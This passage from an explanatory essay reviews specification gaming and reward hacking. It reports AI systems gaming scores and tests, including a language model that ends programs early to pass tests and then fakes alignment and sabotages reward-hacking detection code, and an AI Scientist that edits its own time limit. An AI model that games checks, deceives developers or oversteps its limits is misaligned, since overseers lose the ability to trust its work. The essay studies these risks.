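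Similar failures occur without evolution or reinforcement learning. In one case from Dharna and colleagues, a program learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the original photographs from the maps. A map cannot normally show every detail of a photograph, so the program hid the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is not specific to one optimisation method. Their examples support this, as does the theory, because each method favours whatever improves its score.

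### How often does it happen?

*The many ways AIs behave badly*, a short forum post about the collection by Lehman and colleagues, points out that the collection's examples are things systems have already done, not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. That is a real strength, but the collection doesn't show how often surprises happen, because nobody counted the experiments. Surprises would be common if the 90 submissions from which Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 cases came from 900 experiments, and rare if they came from 90,000. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often they are surprised.

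The sequel by Dharna and colleagues has the same weakness, although it mostly leaves out tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour. Its cases are therefore better evidence that exploits arise in ordinary research, but they still don't show how often this happens.

Better evidence now exists for language models. In the IBM audit, between 0% and 18% of winning programs were exploits, depending on the task, so no single rate applies to every evaluator. The audit compared only two language models, too few to show whether more capable ones exploit flaws more often.

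### Were the flaws easy to fix?

Most of the repairs in Lehman and colleagues' collection took little work. Researchers shuffled the order of the food and poison, corrected a physics calculation or changed a test, and the search then produced useful results. On this evidence, exploits look like ordinary software bugs that delay a project for a few days.

However, the researchers could fix these flaws only because they noticed them, and they could rerun the search because the first attempt had done no harm. The fusion team's repair took little effort too, but it would have come too late if the coils had broken the reactor. We can learn little from these successful repairs about systems whose first serious exploit could do permanent damage.

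Some tasks also needed several repairs. Dharna and colleagues recount an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulator. The playing area had no edge, so the hiders first won by carrying a wall away from the seekers forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to jump onto boxes and ride them over the hiders' walls, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the area's edge.

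Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeatedly repairing rules more systematically. They built 72 simulated institutions, each with written rules and a score for the outcome. Thirty-two were based on real regulations, such as American rules on share trading, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score highly, without asking it to look for loopholes. Each time it found one, they added a rule against it.

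The new rules often closed only the obvious version of a loophole, and the model then found subtler ones. The process never settled into a stable set of rules, but the reward encouraged this by giving strategies a bonus for beating the previous best score. A second language model simulated the consequences of each strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that the strategies would work in a real institution.

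### Does it help if the system understands the goal?

Unlike a genetic algorithm, a language model can read a description of the goal and usually recognise that deleting the answer files does not repair a program. Blind search may therefore be a less relevant guide to the behaviour of systems that understand more.

An experiment with the video game Minecraft gives this argument some support. Dharna and colleagues describe a model that first learned to imitate human players from online videos and then trained by reinforcement learning. It learned to click on a recipe and quickly close the menu, which made an item appear without using any materials. The item was useless, but the scoring code counted it, and the model failed to learn how to make real tools. A version with extra training on the first few minutes of human games avoided this problem. The researchers thought this version was better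 at gathering materials and making basic tools, so it could reach larger rewards that required real items.

Competence helped in that case because the exploit limited how high the score could go. When an exploit earns the highest possible score, knowing the right method doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. That knowledge can even make new exploits possible. In FunSearch, according to Dharna and colleagues, an evolved program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it, which made the task easier.

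A model's understanding also has to influence what it does. Liu and colleagues found that language models' safeguards mainly blocked openly harmful requests. The safeguards rarely blocked requests simply to maximise an outcome, even though the optimisation led to the same kind of loophole.

### Is evolution more prone to exploits than reinforcement learning?

Both methods represent the designer's goal only as a score, so neither has an obvious advantage. Dharna and colleagues argue that the two often find similar exploits. One of their examples is a simulated humanoid that moved quickly on its hips with its feet off the ground, much as Cully's six-legged robot had walked on its elbows.

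The match is weak evidence of what either method would do if it optimized only for speed, because both searches were set up to look for a way to move without using the feet, and both found one. Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained the humanoid by combining reinforcement learning with quality-diversity search. Like Cully's team, they wanted gaits for every possible amount of foot contact, including none. They also removed a rule that ended a trial when the robot's body dropped too low.

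The hide-and-seek agents are a better comparison. They were trained with reinforcement learning and were not asked to find unusual physics, but they still exploited errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects, as evolved creatures had done decades earlier.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the 32 historical regulations, using the same budget and language model for each. In the evolutionary method, the model combined and mutated written strategies, but its own parameters did not change.

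| Method | Known loopholes found | Share of its strategies that used a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting with the updated rules | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolution of written strategies | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, while evolution did no better than independent sampling. But the first strategies that the two methods discovered matched similar shares of the known loopholes, 44.4% under reinforcement learning and 43.4% under evolution. Reinforcement learning moved ahead later, as it changed the model's parameters in response to each reward. Its advantage may therefore come from updating the parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm can also do.

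*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of evolution. The method adds random changes to all of a language model's parameters, scores the altered copies and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. When the researchers rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced meaningless text that was shorter than any real answer, unless they penalised it for moving too far from the original model. The evolution strategy did not do this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a score is harder to exploit when the method has to find a whole neighbourhood of good parameter settings instead of a single one.

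This explanation fits the earlier finding that noise in a simulator can stop a search from relying on fragile exploits. The effect it describes would not prevent an exploit that still works after small changes to the parameters, and an evolution strategy did find the scoring bugs in Q\*bert. Liu's and Qiu's studies suggest different conclusions, but they used different tasks and different kinds of evolution, so neither supports a general ranking of the two methods.

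### A flawed objective or a system with its own goals?

Many arguments about AI risk concern systems that pursue goals, but an exploit does not prove that a system has a goal. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that searched for food and could switch on a blue light. When some robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, Lehman and colleagues report, competing robots evolved to light up beside poison. In other experiments, robots lit up when they found food but drove behind it, where others could not see the light. Selection can produce this apparent deception by favouring robots that signal beside poison or out of sight, even if no robot has any idea of what another believes.

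Some evolved programs seem to resist change. In genetic programming, useless code can spread because it absorbs mutations and crossover that would otherwise damage the working parts. When researchers let another population evolve its own mutation rate, mutation stopped, which also prevented further improvement. This happened without the programs needing any desire to stay the same, because most mutations are harmful and programs that mutated less had better offspring in the short run.

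One practical sign that a system has a goal is that it finds another way to reach the same result when something blocks its usual method. If someone moved Layzell's radio away from the nearby computers, it would lose its signal and could not find another, because the circuit could change only through further selection. The AI Scientist behaved more like a system with a goal when it reached its time limit and edited the limit within the same run. Its goal was probably just to finish the experiment, and nothing in the account suggests that it sought more computing time for other purposes.

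A circuit that exploits one evaluator is also no more likely to exploit another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learned cheating spreads more widely in a language model. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks whose tests were vulnerable to those tricks. One trick was to end the program with a signal of success before the tests could run.

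After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with fictional people who had malicious plans. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but problems remained in tasks where it acted as an agent.

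Changing the instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. They think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being untrustworthy in general, and that the new instructions broke this association. Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often cheating leads to other misbehaviour in normal training. It does show a risk that the evolutionary cases could not, because a circuit or a walking robot has no general idea of cheating.

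### The analogy with natural selection

A system could also acquire the wrong goal even when the score is correct. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Training selects the system for its behaviour, and different objectives can lead to the same behaviour during training. Suppose every maze in training has a green exit. A system that wants to leave the maze and one that wants to reach green objects will score equally well, but they will behave differently in a maze with a red exit and a green wall.

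Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies, but most people do not make decisions by calculating how to spread their genes. Bostrom notes that people use birth control and rarely take up obvious opportunities to have more offspring, such as donating sperm or eggs. A sex drive was enough to produce children in the environment where humans evolved, but it no longer has the same effect now that contraception is available.

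Critics of the analogy argue that natural selection and AI training work too differently for one to predict the other. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that natural selection changes genes, which influence how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns from its own experience. AI training directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. On this view, people learn to like ice cream because they are rewarded for eating it, in an environment different from the one their ancestors evolved in. The closest equivalent in AI would be training a new model with rewards for the wrong behaviour, which developers could avoid by choosing better rewards.

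Pope's objection makes human history weaker evidence of how likely AI systems are to acquire unwanted goals. It doesn't rule out such goals, because the maze example depends only on two objectives earning the same score in training. Developers can vary the colour of the exits, but they first have to work out which accidental patterns their training tasks contain, as Ellefsen and colleagues had to do when their networks learned that food and poison always alternated.
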